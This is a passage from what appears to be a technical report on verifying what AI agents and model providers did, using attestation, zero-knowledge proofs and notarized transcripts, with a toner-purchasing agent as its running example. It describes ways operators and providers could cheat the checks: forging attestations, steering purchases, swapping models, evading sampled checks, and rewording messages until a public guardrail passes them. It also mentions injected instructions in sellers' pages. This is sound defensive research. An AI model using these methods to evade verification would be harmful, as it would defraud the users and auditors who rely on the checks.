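amount₁ + … + amountₙ = 500 − balanceₙ ≤ 500

The agent cannot spend more than $500, whatever the model outputs and even if it outputs nothing. This holds only if the zkVM is sound, the program is correct and the contract pays only against proofs. If the operator also had the password to the office's bank account, it could bypass the program.

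To satisfy "whatever the model said", the programmer must account for replies that a genuine model is unlikely to give but a forger could, such as a price of −$1,000. If A only checked that the price was no higher than the balance, this reply would pass and raise the balance to $1,500, so A also checks that the price is at least zero.

The claim that this model produced the text has no such protection, because it depends only on the TEE's signature, which the operator in this example can produce for any text.

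| Claim about the toner purchase | Evidence it rests on | With a broken TEE |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stayed within its balance | Proof and contract | Survives |
| The new state follows from the old one | Proof and contract | Survives |
| The published code built a prompt from the committed offers | Proof | Survives |
| The published code turned the submitted reply into the payment | Proof | Survives |
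| The losing seller learns nothing about the other offers from the proof | Zero knowledge | Survives |
| The model received that prompt | TEE | Lost |
| The committed weights produced the reply | TEE | Lost |
| The reply used the seed from the beacon | TEE | Lost |
| A separate company that hosts the model cannot read the offers | TEE | Lost |

With a broken TEE, the operator can steer every purchase to a favoured seller and waste up to the whole balance. The office can limit this damage by moving more of the decision into the program. Suppose A also rejects any offer more than 5% above the cheapest one. The highest acceptable price is then $451.50, and the operator can no longer choose the $465 offer, even with a forged reply. But this rule also depends on the offers d, which must be authentic because an operator who could delete the $430 offer would make the $465 one the cheapest.

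Each rule of this kind reduces what the office must entrust to the hardware, but also what it gains from the model. If A always took the cheapest offer, the agent would need no language model. The hybrid is most useful where a program can rule out unacceptable options but cannot pick the best of the rest, for instance when the offers differ in quality or delivery terms.

If the zkVM is broken instead, the operator could prove a payment far above the agent's balance and take money belonging to the office's other agents. The contract should therefore have a public cap on each payment as a second defence. The TEE's records would remain genuine, but the contract never receives them. An auditor who obtains the records and the prompts directly could still establish what the model output.

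### When the model is behind a closed API

The hybrid needs a provider that returns signed records, and the largest providers do not offer them. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference, and Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock do not expose it to users of their model APIs. The paper estimates that providers could adapt their existing infrastructure within two to three years if a regulator required it. Until then, an agent that uses these models needs evidence it can collect without the provider's help.

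An ordinary encrypted web connection (TLS) does not supply it. The server proves its identity to the client when they connect, but after that both sides encrypt and authenticate messages with shared keys. The client could use those keys to forge a reply, so a saved conversation does not prove to anyone else what the server sent.

A notarized TLS transcript, which Grigor and colleagues call a Web Proof, adds a second party called a notary:

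1. The client and the notary open the connection together. Each holds only part of the keys, and neither can complete the session alone.
2. They jointly compute the encrypted messages. The notary sees neither the text nor the name of the server.
3. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript.
4. The client reveals selected parts to the verifier, such as the reply, and keeps others hidden, such as its password for the API.

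The server handles the request as usual and needs no changes. In VET, the Agent Identity Document contains hashes of the code that turns the agent's text into a web request and the code that reads the response. The verifier checks that the revealed request and response fit this code. A losing seller could not make this check without seeing the prompt, but in the hybrid the zkVM could check the notary's signature instead of the TEE's and keep the prompt private.

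The transcript identifies the server through its certificate. If the agent connects to OpenAI's API, the office learns that OpenAI's server received this prompt and sent this reply. The response usually also names a model, but the name is just text that the server wrote, like "large-v3" in the inadequate inference record. A provider can substitute a smaller model and leave the name unchanged, and the transcript will still be genuine. Allen and colleagues describe the same limit for any service that brings web data to a contract.

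The variant therefore protects the office against the agent's operator, but the office must still trust the provider. The claim in the table above that "the committed weights produced the reply" becomes "this company's server sent the reply". This may be enough for many offices, since a large provider has no stake in which toner they buy.

The office must also trust the notary, because a notary that colludes with the operator can sign any conversation they invent. Grigor and colleagues suggest using an independent organisation as the notary, requiring several notaries to act together, or running the notary in a TEE. Using a TEE helps little if the operator owns the machine, for the same reasons as with any other TEE.

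Transcripts lack several fields of the full record. VET acknowledges that it does not protect against replayed proofs and suggests timestamps or a randomness beacon. The agent's program can provide part of this protection by writing the request identifier into the prompt, which the transcript includes. Repeated querying is harder to stop, because the provider keeps no public count of the agent's calls and probably does not use the beacon's seed. A notary could agree to sign only one session per registered request. The operator could still break off a session after reading the reply, so the contract would have to count unfinished requests here too.

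### VET's measurements and its trading agent

Grigor and colleagues compared Web Proofs with direct calls and with a TEE proxy, a TEE that forwards the request and signs the exchange. The proxy is simpler and faster than Web Proofs, but it has access to the text, so the operator of its machine could read prompts and passwords if the TEE leaked. Each test used a 500-byte request and a 1 KB response. The multiples are relative to the direct call's time.

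| Model | Direct call | TEE proxy | Web Proof, first message | Web Proof, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 2.29 s (1.05×) | 3.30 s (1.51×) | 7.30 s (3.35×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 1.97 s (1.09×) | 2.46 s (1.37×) | 6.61 s (3.67×) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 4.68 s (1.02×) | 5.34 s (1.16×) | 8.86 s (1.93×) |
| Mistral 3B | 0.75 s | 0.76 s (1.00×) | 1.33 s (1.77×) | 5.94 s (7.89×) |
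| Mistral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.06 s (1.18×) | 1.59 s (1.77×) | 6.03 s (6.70×) |

The paper's summary gives the overhead as typically below three times. That is true of the first message for all five models, but by the 32nd message it is true only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The delay grows because the agent resends the whole conversation with every message, and the notary's work depends on the length of the transcript. Because that work does not depend on the size of the model, the fastest models have the largest multiples. The later multiples may be somewhat too high, since the baseline is a single short direct call, and a direct call with a long history would also take longer. Agents can limit the growth by summarizing older messages.

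When the agent used a single long connection for six messages, setup took about 9.8 seconds, and the notary could not support more than six messages. Grigor and colleagues instead have the agent open a new connection for each message while the previous one is still in use, which cut the setup time to about 1.5 seconds and allowed 32 messages. Running the notary in an Intel TDX virtual machine increased the total for 32 messages from 136 to 152 seconds.

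The public notary in these tests accepts at most 4 KB of outgoing data per session. The purchasing agent's 8,000-byte prompt would not fit, so the office would need a notary with a higher limit, like the 64 KB one that Grigor and colleagues ran themselves.

They also built a trading agent, VeriTrade, which combines both methods. It fetches cryptocurrency prices from CoinGecko and market sentiment from Polymarket through a TEE proxy, because this data is public and only its integrity matters. It then gets a decision from Claude Haiku 4.5 over a notarized connection, which hides the prompt and the API password from the notary. The agent trades on the CoW Swap exchange, and each trade comes with a trace that anyone can check on a web page. Over 20 runs each, a decision took an average of 5.8 seconds with a Web Proof and 4.2 seconds with a TEE proxy, a difference that hardly matters for an agent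 that trades periodically.

A valid trace shows that the trade followed from the declared configuration and from replies that Anthropic's server sent. VeriTrade's host can still choose when to query the server and which results to publish. The host could run ten copies of the agent for a month and show investors only the most profitable one, with a valid proof for every trade.

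## Attesting the whole agent, proving the whole agent, or proving only on dispute

The hybrid has three main alternatives. The first runs the agent's code in a TEE beside the model, so a single attestation covers both. The second proves both the model's computation and the code's execution. The third acts on an attestation immediately and requires a proof only for random checks or after a dispute. For the toner purchase, they compare as follows.

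| Design | What the office must trust | Who can read the offers | When the evidence arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attest everything | The chip maker, everyone with physical access to the server, and the code in the TEE | Nobody, unless the TEE leaks | With the reply |
| Prove everything | The proof system and its software, and a notary for web data | Whoever computes the proof | Minutes later for a tiny model, much later for a large one |
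| Attest first, prove on dispute | The TEE at first, and later a large enough deposit and someone who reruns calls | Anyone who reruns the call | With the reply, but final only after a waiting period |

### An agent and its model in one TEE

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that runs many agents and a language model in one AMD confidential virtual machine with an H100 GPU. Omega separates the agents with privilege levels, a feature of AMD's processors, because a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent would take about 18 seconds to start. A small monitor has the highest privilege, the software that manages the agents comes next, and the agents and the model have the lowest. Agents have no network connection of their own, so every tool call goes through the managing software, which checks it against a policy before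 passing it on.

A policy can restrict a call's destination, function and arguments, as well as the number of calls. For the toner purchase, it could limit each task to one payment of at most $500 to a listed seller. No output from the model can bypass this rule, even if a seller's page contains hidden instructions.

Omega avoids attesting everything again for each request. The user first checks the platform, which takes 8.3 seconds. Attesting the model takes another 15.6 seconds and attesting the agent's code takes 1.6 seconds, but Omega stores the resulting hashes. For later requests, it hashes only the input, the user's policy and the result, and reports these new hashes with the stored ones. This adds about 200 milliseconds.

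On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, each turn took 7% longer with Omega than with ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than with containers, a lighter way to run programs. These figures exclude hashing time. The paper says Omega matches the speed of non-confidential systems, which is roughly true of the virtual machines but not of the containers.

Bodea and colleagues also tested the policies against five kinds of attack. The policies cut the attacks' success rate from 90–100% to zero, but each was written for the attack it had to stop. The policy for an attack that changed the amount of a money transfer asked the user to confirm, which wouldn't work for an unattended purchasing agent. Blocking a bad tool call also doesn't make the agent choose the right one. With the best of three models, 99% of tool calls were correct without an attack, 71% under attack, and 81% under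 attack with the policy on.

The tested prototype had neither the privilege levels nor measured boot. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate measurement that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time, but this does not measure how well the levels would keep a hostile agent away from the policy software.

*KNOX* restricts the agent further. A planning model reads the user's request before any outside text arrives and lists the expected tool calls with their parameters. A monitor in the TEE then blocks any call whose hash differs from the next one on the list. One quote covers the chain of calls and decisions, and attestation adds less than 1% to the running time. This design would stop the purchasing agent from being diverted, but it would also block the purchase, because the price isn't available to the planner until the agent has fetched the offers. The office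 would have to split the purchase into two requests and name the seller and the price in the second.

### What an attested guardrail shows about safety

A guardrail is a filter that blocks unsafe inputs, replies or tool calls. Users of someone else's agent normally have to trust the developer's claim that it has one. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* describes a system that gives users evidence of the guardrail while keeping the agent private. The TEE first loads and measures a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, which the measurement does not cover, and passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail. The TEE signs the measurement together with a hash of the input and the reply.

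The prototype runs OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro TEE. The developer rents the server and has no physical access to it, so the developer cannot carry out the interposer attacks, but users must trust Amazon instead. The language model, GPT-5.1, runs outside the TEE behind an ordinary API, so the attestation covers the agent's wrapper but none of the tensor computation, and OpenAI can read the prompts.

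The team tested a content filter, Llama Guard 3, and a fact checker, Loki.

| Step | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Reply, content test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Fact checker | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Reply, fact test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

The paper gives an average of 34%, which matches the two steps of the content test, but the average of all four is 30%. Individual replies varied a lot, so these percentages are rough. Attestation adds 98 milliseconds and the user's check adds 5. The server costs 18.5 times as much as the cheapest suitable one without a TEE, but still only 19 cents an hour.

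A valid attestation shows that the guardrail ran, but the paper warns developers not to advertise this as proof of safety. In the content test, Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were harmless. Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also test rewordings of a harmful message on a private copy until one passes. If each rewording had a 46% chance of passing, this would take about two attempts. The private agent might also switch off the guardrail if it can run commands inside the TEE. To prevent this, the wrapper should accept only prompts and settings from the developer, not executable code.

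How useful the attestation is to the office depends on the rule it covers. If the code is right and the balance is current, a check that a price is no higher than the balance is always right, so an attestation that the check ran is good evidence that the agent stayed within its limit. A filter for hidden instructions in sellers' pages can make mistakes even when its code runs correctly, and attesting that it ran does not make it more accurate.

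### The case for and against a single TEE

Attesting the whole agent requires only one kind of evidence. The model's reply goes straight to the agent's code inside the TEE, so the operator cannot substitute a different reply or prompt. The hybrid must compare commitments to prevent such substitutions. Developers can use ordinary languages and existing programs. The evidence arrives with the reply, and the prompt can stay hidden from the machine's owner.

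The main argument against attesting the whole agent is that all the guarantees fail together. Omega's policy, its log and its statement about the model all depend on AMD's report. An operator who can forge that report can run an agent without a policy and sign a log showing that the policy approved a $5,000 payment. The hybrid would still enforce the spending limit. A public cap in the payment contract would provide part of this protection without any proof, but it would not enforce a private balance or a more complicated rule.

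Putting more code in the TEE also gives an intruder more to attack. Omega's trusted part includes Linux and a manager written in Python. Bodea and colleagues assume that a component keeps behaving as measured once Omega has accepted it, and they exclude physical and side-channel attacks. The first assumption can fail without an attack on the hardware, as it did in the NEAR AI break-in, where the attacker took over a program that was already running.

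### One proof for a whole transcript

A fully proved agent would not depend on a chip maker. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves the model's computation from the first table lookup to the choice of each token, and links the results of the agent's tool calls to the proof.

Proving each new token separately would repeat a lot of work. For a transcript of 512 tokens, the first proof covers one position, the second covers two, and so on, which adds up to

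1 + 2 + … + 512 = 131,328

positions. zkAgent proves a single pass over the finished transcript, which has only 512 positions, about 256 times fewer. FlashProve and Sable use the same shortcut for single replies. zkAgent extends it to transcripts in which the model writes some of the text and tools supply the rest. Text from the model must follow from its scores. Text from a tool must match a separate proof, either a zkVM proof that the tool's program ran correctly or a proof about an encrypted web connection. Proofs of the second kind usually depend on a notary or a similar third party, so even this design is rarely free of trusted parties.

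One pass is enough only if the agent only adds text to the end of the transcript. If the agent replaces old messages with a summary to save space, the model then runs on a different text, which needs its own pass.

The converted model uses scale factors that depend on its weights but not on the input, so that every honest run has a valid proof, a property that Sable cannot guarantee.

The tests used GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. For 512 tokens, proving took 0.40 seconds per token, or about three and a half minutes, and checking took 0.42 seconds. Proving a run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds. At the GPT-2 rate, that is about 250 tokens, which is very short for a coding assistant's run.

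The paper reports that zkAgent proves 767 times faster than zkGPT, a 2025 system that proves one forward pass at a time. zkAgent's lead over other provers of whole sequences is much smaller. Xia and colleagues list 0.30 seconds per token for a newer version of zkAgent, compared with 0.34 to 0.47 for Gailly and colleagues' DeepProve on the same model. All these figures come from servers without a GPU.

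Agents use much larger models. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 137 times as many parameters per token as the smallest GPT-2. If proving time grew in proportion, zkAgent would take almost a minute per token, and more than 33 hours for the 2,200 tokens of the toner request and its reply. FlashProve is several thousand times faster per parameter and token, partly because it uses a GPU. Cryptographic proofs are therefore feasible for large models, but nobody has yet shown a prover that handles a model of that size and a complete agent with its tools.

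Memory is another obstacle. Xia and colleagues found that DeepProve used 60 GB of main memory for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024, with a model of only 270 million parameters. Proving the whole sequence at once avoids repeated work but makes the proof larger, and agent transcripts often contain many thousands of tokens.

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) argues that personal agents cannot wait minutes for a proof and that users cannot afford the hardware to make one. The objection it considers most serious is that a false answer can carry a valid proof. This applies equally to attestation, so it gives no reason to prefer either kind of evidence.

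### Attest first and prove later

Chan, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic TEE-Rollups*, want the speed of attestation without depending on it forever. Their design, from the company DGrid AI, has four steps:

1. The user encrypts a request for the TEE. The TEE runs the model and signs hashes of the request and the reply.
2. The provider publishes the signed reply. The user can act on it immediately.
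3. For each batch of replies, a random draw decides whether the provider must prove one of them. The suggested probability is about 1%. If the proof fails, the provider loses a deposit.
4. If the draw does not select the batch, a challenge window opens. Anyone can rerun a call and dispute the reply. The dispute works as in refereed delegation, with a contract as the referee that recomputes the first matrix product where the two runs differ.

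The reply becomes final when the window closes. Chan and colleagues say the window is typically seven days in existing systems of this kind. A seller who ships the toner before then has to rely on the attestation.

With this design, a stolen TEE key is not enough to make a false reply final, because someone who reruns the model gets a different result and can prove it to the contract. But this protection requires public weights and a visible prompt. The user encrypts the request and the provider publishes the reply without it, so an outsider cannot rerun the model. The office could check its own calls, or it could let outsiders check them by revealing the prompts, which would also reveal the competing offers.

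Both sides must also use exactly reproducible arithmetic. The randomly selected proofs concern an integer model, so an honest provider that serves an ordinary floating-point model could lose its deposit over a rounding difference. The final step in a dispute is also expensive. At Ethereum's price of 5 gas per multiplication, multiplying a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by a vector uses over 80 million gas, nearly 20 times as much as checking an Intel quote directly, so the search would have to continue until only a small part of the product remains.

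### Claimed costs and simulated hardware

Chan and colleagues report a cost of $0.07 per query, an average delay of 0.8 seconds and a speed 1,400 times that of a pure proof. They obtained these results without a confidential GPU, by simulating H100s with overhead figures from NVIDIA's published benchmarks. They estimated the blockchain fees on a test copy of Ethereum.

The figures also leave out the random proofs. The paper gives 1,200 seconds for a pure proof of a 7-billion-parameter model and $45 for checking a proof on the blockchain. If 1% of queries need a proof, the average query bears

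0.01 × 1,200 s = 12 s

0.01 × $45 = $0.45

in addition to the 0.8 seconds and the $0.07. Most users would not notice the 12 seconds, because they act on the attestation before any proof exists. But someone has to pay the 45 cents, which are more than six times the advertised total.

Even the $45 is doubtful. According to the paper, checking a proof takes about 350,000 gas and checking a TEE signature about 40,000, a ratio of roughly nine to one. But the dollar figures it gives are $45 and $0.02, a ratio of more than two thousand to one, and no single gas price can produce both. If the signature costs $0.02, the proof costs about 18 cents, and the saving over pure proofs on the blockchain is far smaller than claimed.

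The published algorithm also checks fewer replies than the cost formula assumes. It selects 1% of the batches and then one reply from each selected batch. With 100 replies per batch, the chance that a particular reply needs a proof is one in ten thousand. Proving so few replies takes little computation but weakens the deterrent.

### How often to check

Suppose a provider gains G if a cheat succeeds and loses L if it is caught, which happens with probability p. Chan and colleagues start from the condition that cheating does not pay if

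(1 − p) × G < p × L

Solving for p gives the share of calls that the system must check:

p > G / (G + L)

If the operator would earn $35 by steering the office from the $430 toner to the $465 one, and would lose a $1,000 deposit if caught, the system must check at least 3.4% of calls. With a $10,000 deposit, 0.35% is enough.

The same condition gives the smallest effective penalty for a fixed rate of checking:

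L > G × (1 − p) / p

At a rate of 1%, a provider that keeps cheating succeeds 99 times on average before it is caught, so the penalty must be more than 99 times the gain. The first row of the table uses the paper's prices of $0.90 per million tokens for a large model and $0.10 for a small one.

| Cheat | Gain | Penalty needed if p is 1% | Penalty needed if p is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model answers a 2,200-token request | $0.0018 | $0.17 | $18 |
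| The agent pays $465 instead of $430 | $35 | $3,465 | About $350,000 |
| The operator takes the whole $500 | $500 | $49,500 | About $5 million |

Random checks are thus a low-overhead way to stop a provider from skimping on computation. They work poorly against someone who wants a particular result, because that person's gain depends on the value of the decision and can be thousands of times the price of the call. This table can be compared directly with Chan and colleagues' checks of whole calls, but not with samples within a forward pass, because a sample may miss a small change even when the system checks the call.

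One deposit may also have to cover many cheats at once. Suppose an operator with a $3,465 deposit runs agents for a thousand offices and steers all of them to the expensive toner on the same day. At a checking rate of 1%, the operator will almost certainly be caught at least once and lose the deposit, but it keeps the gain from about 990 purchases, or $34,650. To prevent this, the contract must limit the total value of unsettled calls to what the deposit can cover.

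Volunteers who rerun calls increase the chance of detection. If they find a given cheat with probability f and the random proofs find it with probability ρ, the total is

p = 1 − (1 − ρ)(1 − f)

With ρ at 1% and f at 50%, p is 50.5%. Chan and colleagues assume at least one honest watcher, so they let f approach 1. That watcher would have to spend about as much on computing as the provider, and would earn nothing as long as everyone is honest. Grigor and colleagues list such economic assumptions and complicated dispute procedures as drawbacks of optimistic designs. The office should set f to zero unless it knows who is watching and who pays them.

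A deposit also does not deter a sponsor who will pay any penalty to influence one decision. The penalty compensates the office for a bad purchase only if the contract directs that money to the office.

### Requiring both kinds of evidence, or accepting either

For a $1,000 trade, Chan and colleagues suggest raising the rate of random proofs to 100%. If the contract also waits for the proof before it pays, the same computation needs a valid attestation and a valid proof. A forger must then break both. In the notation of the composition theorem, where Adv is the class of adversaries that a method withstands,

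Adv(both required) = Adv(TEE) ∪ Adv(proof)

The union symbol (∪) means that the combination withstands every adversary that at least one of the methods withstands. For example, an operator with a stolen TEE key still cannot produce the proof, and someone who knows of a bug in the proof software still cannot produce the attestation.

A contract that accepts either kind of evidence gives the opposite result:

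Adv(either accepted) = Adv(TEE) ∩ Adv(proof)

The forger can now choose the weaker method. The hybrid has the same intersection for its transcript as a whole.

Suppose an operator has a 10% chance of being able to forge attestations and an independent 2% chance of being able to forge proofs. Suppose also that an honest provider's TEE works 99% of the time and its prover 98% of the time.

| | Both required | Either accepted |
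|---|---|---|
| Chance that a forgery is possible | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| Chance that an honest provider has enough evidence | 97.0% | 99.98% |
| When the evidence is complete | When the slower method finishes | When the faster method finishes |

Accepting either therefore makes sense as protection against outages only for payments the office can afford to lose. Designers can also introduce this arrangement without noticing, for instance when a contract accepts a proof from any one of several zkVMs, as Automata Network's does.

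The 0.2% figure assumes that the two methods fail independently, but some failures affect both. If the published program has a bug, the TEE will attest the faulty program and the proof will confirm that it ran correctly. The same happens if someone publishes the wrong commitment to the weights. Both methods must also cover the same function and the same values, so the TEE has to run the integer model that the prover can handle.

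Requiring a proof as well as an attestation adds no secrecy. The prover needs the prompt and every intermediate value, so if it runs outside the TEE, the offers can leak from two places. Running the prover inside a TEE would avoid this if the software works there, but SP1's GPU prover does not.

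## What the cost gap means for a deployed agent

Buying one batch of toner takes a single model call. Suppose the office asks the agent to restock the whole supply room, and the agent makes 40 model calls to search catalogues, compare offers and ask sellers about delivery before it sends one payment.

### A budget for 40 calls

The table assumes a model the size of Qwen2.5-32B and a GPU that costs $2.50 an hour, the price Solberg uses. Each call covers 4,096 tokens of prompt and reply, or 16,384 in the last column.

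| | Attestation only | Hybrid | Full proof | Full proof, 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added GPU time | 0.4–3.4 s | About 8 min | 62 min | 4.4 h |
| Added cost | Under 1 cent | About 33 cents | $2.56 | About $11 |
| Delay before the payment | Under 1 s | 12 s to 8 min | 1.5 to 62 min | 7 min to 4.4 h |
| Data sent | Under 1 MB | Under 1 MB | 5.3 GiB | 13.5 GiB |
| Time to check | About 0.3 s | Under 0.1 s | 12.5 min | 27 min |

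The full-proof columns are Solberg's measurements of Sable for one call, multiplied by 40. At 4,096 tokens:

40 × 92.5 s = 3,700 s, or about 62 minutes

40 × $0.064 = $2.56

40 × 134.8 MiB = 5,392 MiB, or about 5.3 GiB

40 × 18.8 s = 752 s, or about 12.5 minutes

At 16,384 tokens, proving takes 40 × 397.5 s = 15,900 s. These columns cover only the model calls, and proving the agent's program as well would add about five minutes. The payment may not have to wait the full 62 minutes, because the calls can be proved independently once the replies exist. With 40 GPUs, the last proof arrives 92.5 seconds after the last call, and the total GPU time is the same.

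The baseline for attestation is ordinary FP8 serving, which takes about 1.06 seconds per call. The session uses about 42 seconds of GPU time and costs 3 cents. The throughput losses of 1.0–7.5% that NVIDIA measured would add 0.4 to 3.4 seconds to the session, and even the 39% loss that Asad and Grunseid found with untuned software would add 27 seconds. The client checks one hardware quote and 40 signatures, which takes about a quarter of a second at the instruction counts used earlier.

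The hybrid column is an estimate. The agent's program handles about twice as much text as in the toner example, so it runs roughly 12 million instructions per call. A prover that handles a million cycles per second takes 12 seconds per call and 480 seconds for the session, plus some time to compress the result into one proof. If it works while the agent is running, only the last few turns remain to be proved when the payment is due. On slower hardware, at the 40 seconds per turn that Lin and colleagues measured on an Apple M1 computer, proving the session would take 27 minutes. These times exclude the occasional proof for the TEE's signing key.

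Solberg plans to reduce the data and the checking time by proving the verifier's computation, as a zkVM does with recursion. The hashing part of this second proof should take about 5.5 seconds per call, or 6% of the main proof's time. The circuits for the verifier's remaining arithmetic and the layers that would add zero knowledge do not exist yet. Recursion would not shorten the 62 minutes of proving.

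FlashProve looks faster, but its window ends at 1,024 tokens. The toner request and its reply, at about 2,200 tokens, would not fit. If all 40 calls were short enough, the session would need

40 × 1,024 ÷ 110 = 372 s

of GPU time, 751 MB of proofs and 14 minutes of checking on one CPU thread. The speed of 110 tokens per second comes from batches of 24 requests, and one agent cannot fill a batch, because its next request depends on the last reply. A provider could fill the batch with other customers' requests. This keeps the throughput high, but each proof still takes the 223 seconds of the whole batch. An agent that waited for a proof after every call would wait about 2.5 hours in total.

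The company Attestable claims much smaller proofs. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, each proof is 4.35 to 7.92 MiB and a CPU checks it in 157 to 648 milliseconds. The proofs for 40 calls would total at most 317 MiB and take at most 26 seconds to check. Generating them would still take about 35 minutes at the claimed speed of 77 tokens per second for batches of four 4,096-token sequences. Attestable calls these alpha results and has not published how much memory its prover needs.

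### One proof for the whole transcript

The budget treats the 40 calls as unrelated texts. In many agents, each prompt instead repeats the previous one and adds to it. Grigor and colleagues build this into their definition of an agent, as a loop that appends every tool result to the transcript. Suppose the transcript grows evenly to 16,384 tokens, or about 410 tokens per call. Separate proofs then cover

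410 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 410 × 820 = about 336,000 tokens

whereas one proof at the end covers 16,384, about 20 times fewer. This is zkAgent's shortcut, applied to a session of separate calls.

Proving time does not grow exactly in line with the number of tokens. Solberg's three timings for Qwen2.5-32B fit the formula

T = 39 + 41.5n + 12n² seconds

where n is the length in units of 4,096 tokens. The first term is work that sequences in the same proof can share, the second grows with the text, and the third is mostly attention. With three timings and three coefficients, the formula fits by construction. But it puts attention at about half the work for 16,384 tokens, which agrees with Solberg's own account. It gives these estimates for the session:

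| When the provider makes a proof | Proofs | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every call | 40 | 2.1 h | $5.29 |
| After every tenth call | 4 | 16 min | 65 cents |
| Once, at the end | 1 | 6.6 min | 28 cents |

The saving lasts only while the history stays unedited. Summarizing the history, changing the system prompt partway through, or removing hidden reasoning from earlier turns requires another proof, so context management that reduces the work of inference can increase the work of proving.

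The proof must also separate text the model generated from tool results, as zkAgent's does. Otherwise the operator could insert "The $430 offer has expired" and call it a tool result. Sable's published statement covers one prompt and one reply, and Solberg accepts tool output in the prompt only if the client can check where it came from. Checking several replies in one transcript would require extending the statement, but this should add little proving time.

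The random seed for each reply must come from a number that appears only after the tool result is fixed, as with the beacon in the hybrid design. If one number fixed the seeds for the whole session, the operator could predict the model's reply to any possible tool result, then keep adding harmless spaces to a seller's page until the model chose the seller the operator preferred.

A single proof produced at the end of a conversation comes too late to authorize a payment partway through, so Song proposes linking separate proofs. Every reply comes with a state anchor, a commitment to the state of the conversation, and the next proof must start from that anchor. This prevents a provider from changing the history between turns. The anchor is sent alongside the reply because a reply that included it would have to contain a commitment to itself.

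### Why the gap matters more for agents than for chat

A person may spend two minutes reading a chatbot's advice. A proof can arrive in that time, and if it fails, the person can ignore the advice. An agent puts the reply into its next prompt within milliseconds. If the proof for the third call fails after the fortieth call, the agent's operator has to discard the 37 later calls and cannot reverse a payment already made on a blockchain.

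Waiting for a proof after every call avoids this, but it prevents the provider from making the proofs in parallel. The fourth prompt does not exist until the agent has accepted the third reply, so 40 GPUs are no faster than one and the session takes more than an hour. It is better to let the agent continue on unproved replies while it only reads and compares, and to hold any action it cannot undo until proofs have arrived for all the replies that led to it. Some minor steps are also irreversible, such as asking a seller a question that may reveal which competing offers the office has.

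The overhead of proving relative to inference also increases as the context grows. Production servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed (prefix caching) and compute only the new part at each call, whereas a separate proof for each call covers the old text again. Solberg's reported factor of 41 to 50 compares a proof with computing the same tokens from the beginning, so it understates the overhead of proving every call in a long session.

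A long session makes it more likely that a random check happens somewhere. If the provider proves 1% of replies, the most that Song suggests, the chance that it has to prove at least one of 40 calls is

1 − 0.99^40 = 33%

But the one call that selects the seller still has only a 1% chance.

The risk that an honest service fails to produce a proof also grows with the number of calls in a session. Song's target is at most one such failure in 2^20 replies, or about a million. At that rate, if one missing proof blocks the payment, about one 40-call session in 26,000 would fail. The office could accept that, but a prover that failed once in a thousand replies would block about 4% of sessions.

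### Which uses can wait

| Use | Delay it tolerates | Evidence that suits it now |
|---|---|---|
| Gate a payment | Seconds at an online checkout, hours for many office orders | Hybrid, or a full proof if the seller can wait |
| Answer a counterparty | Seconds | Attestation, or the hybrid if some inputs must stay private |
| Audit a past session | Days or months | Re-execution or a full proof |
| Confirm that the tested model is the one served | Days | Full proofs of a random sample |

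The cost of a full proof is often small compared with a payment. $2.56 is about 0.5% of the agent's $500 budget. Whether it is worth paying depends on how likely the operator is to forge an attestation. If a forged reply would cost the office $35 by steering it to the expensive toner, 40 separate proofs pay for themselves only if the chance of forgery is above

$2.56 ÷ $35 = 7%

With one 28-cent proof for the transcript, the threshold falls to 0.8%. For a $50,000 order that a forged reply could waste entirely, even the 40 proofs are worthwhile once the chance of forgery reaches about 1 in 20,000. This assumes the proof arrives before the payment is released. The contract can make the wait easier for the seller by reserving the payment immediately and releasing it when the proof arrives.

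A counterparty usually cannot wait that long. A seller who holds stock for the agent may want evidence within a few seconds that the request came from the published program, and has no reason to download gigabytes for one order. A Sable verifier also sees the full prompt, including the competing offers, and faster verification would not change that. The hybrid's short zero-knowledge proof suits this case better, as long as the seller accepts the TEE's attestation about the model.

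For an audit, the proving time hardly matters, and the provider can run the prover at night on idle GPUs. But the office has to plan for a proof before the session starts, because a proof made a year later succeeds only if the provider served the exact integer model and kept the tokens and seeds. In Solberg's tests, a call of this size takes 1.86 seconds with the integer engine and about 1.06 seconds with FP8. Keeping a later proof possible adds about 32 seconds of GPU time to the session, compared with at most 3.4 seconds for attestation at NVIDIA's rates. The integer engine is new, and better kernels may reduce the extra time.

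An auditor with a GPU is often better off rerunning the session than checking the proofs. Sable requires open weights and shows the verifier every token, so the auditor can repeat the calls. This takes about 74 seconds and 5 cents of GPU time. The proofs cost the provider $2.56 and take the auditor 12.5 minutes to check on one CPU core. They are useful if the auditor has no suitable GPU, or if many people need to check the same session.

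Confirming which model a provider serves is the easiest case, because an evaluator can check a sample. If the provider has substituted another model in 10% of its replies, 44 random checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one substitution. FlashProve can produce 44 proofs in two batches in about seven and a half minutes. The provider must sign its replies before it learns which ones the evaluator will choose, and a missing proof must count against it. The sample must also include ordinary customers' requests, since a provider might recognize an evaluator's test questions. However, because of FlashProve's limited window, a provider could use the genuine model for every request under 1,024 tokens and a cheaper one for the rest, undetected.

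According to Infobae, Anthropic proposes four uses for FlashProve: checks by evaluators, checks by regulators, detecting a compromised server, and showing that a particular model carried out a security analysis. None of them requires an agent to wait for a proof before it acts.

### What the results of November 2026 change

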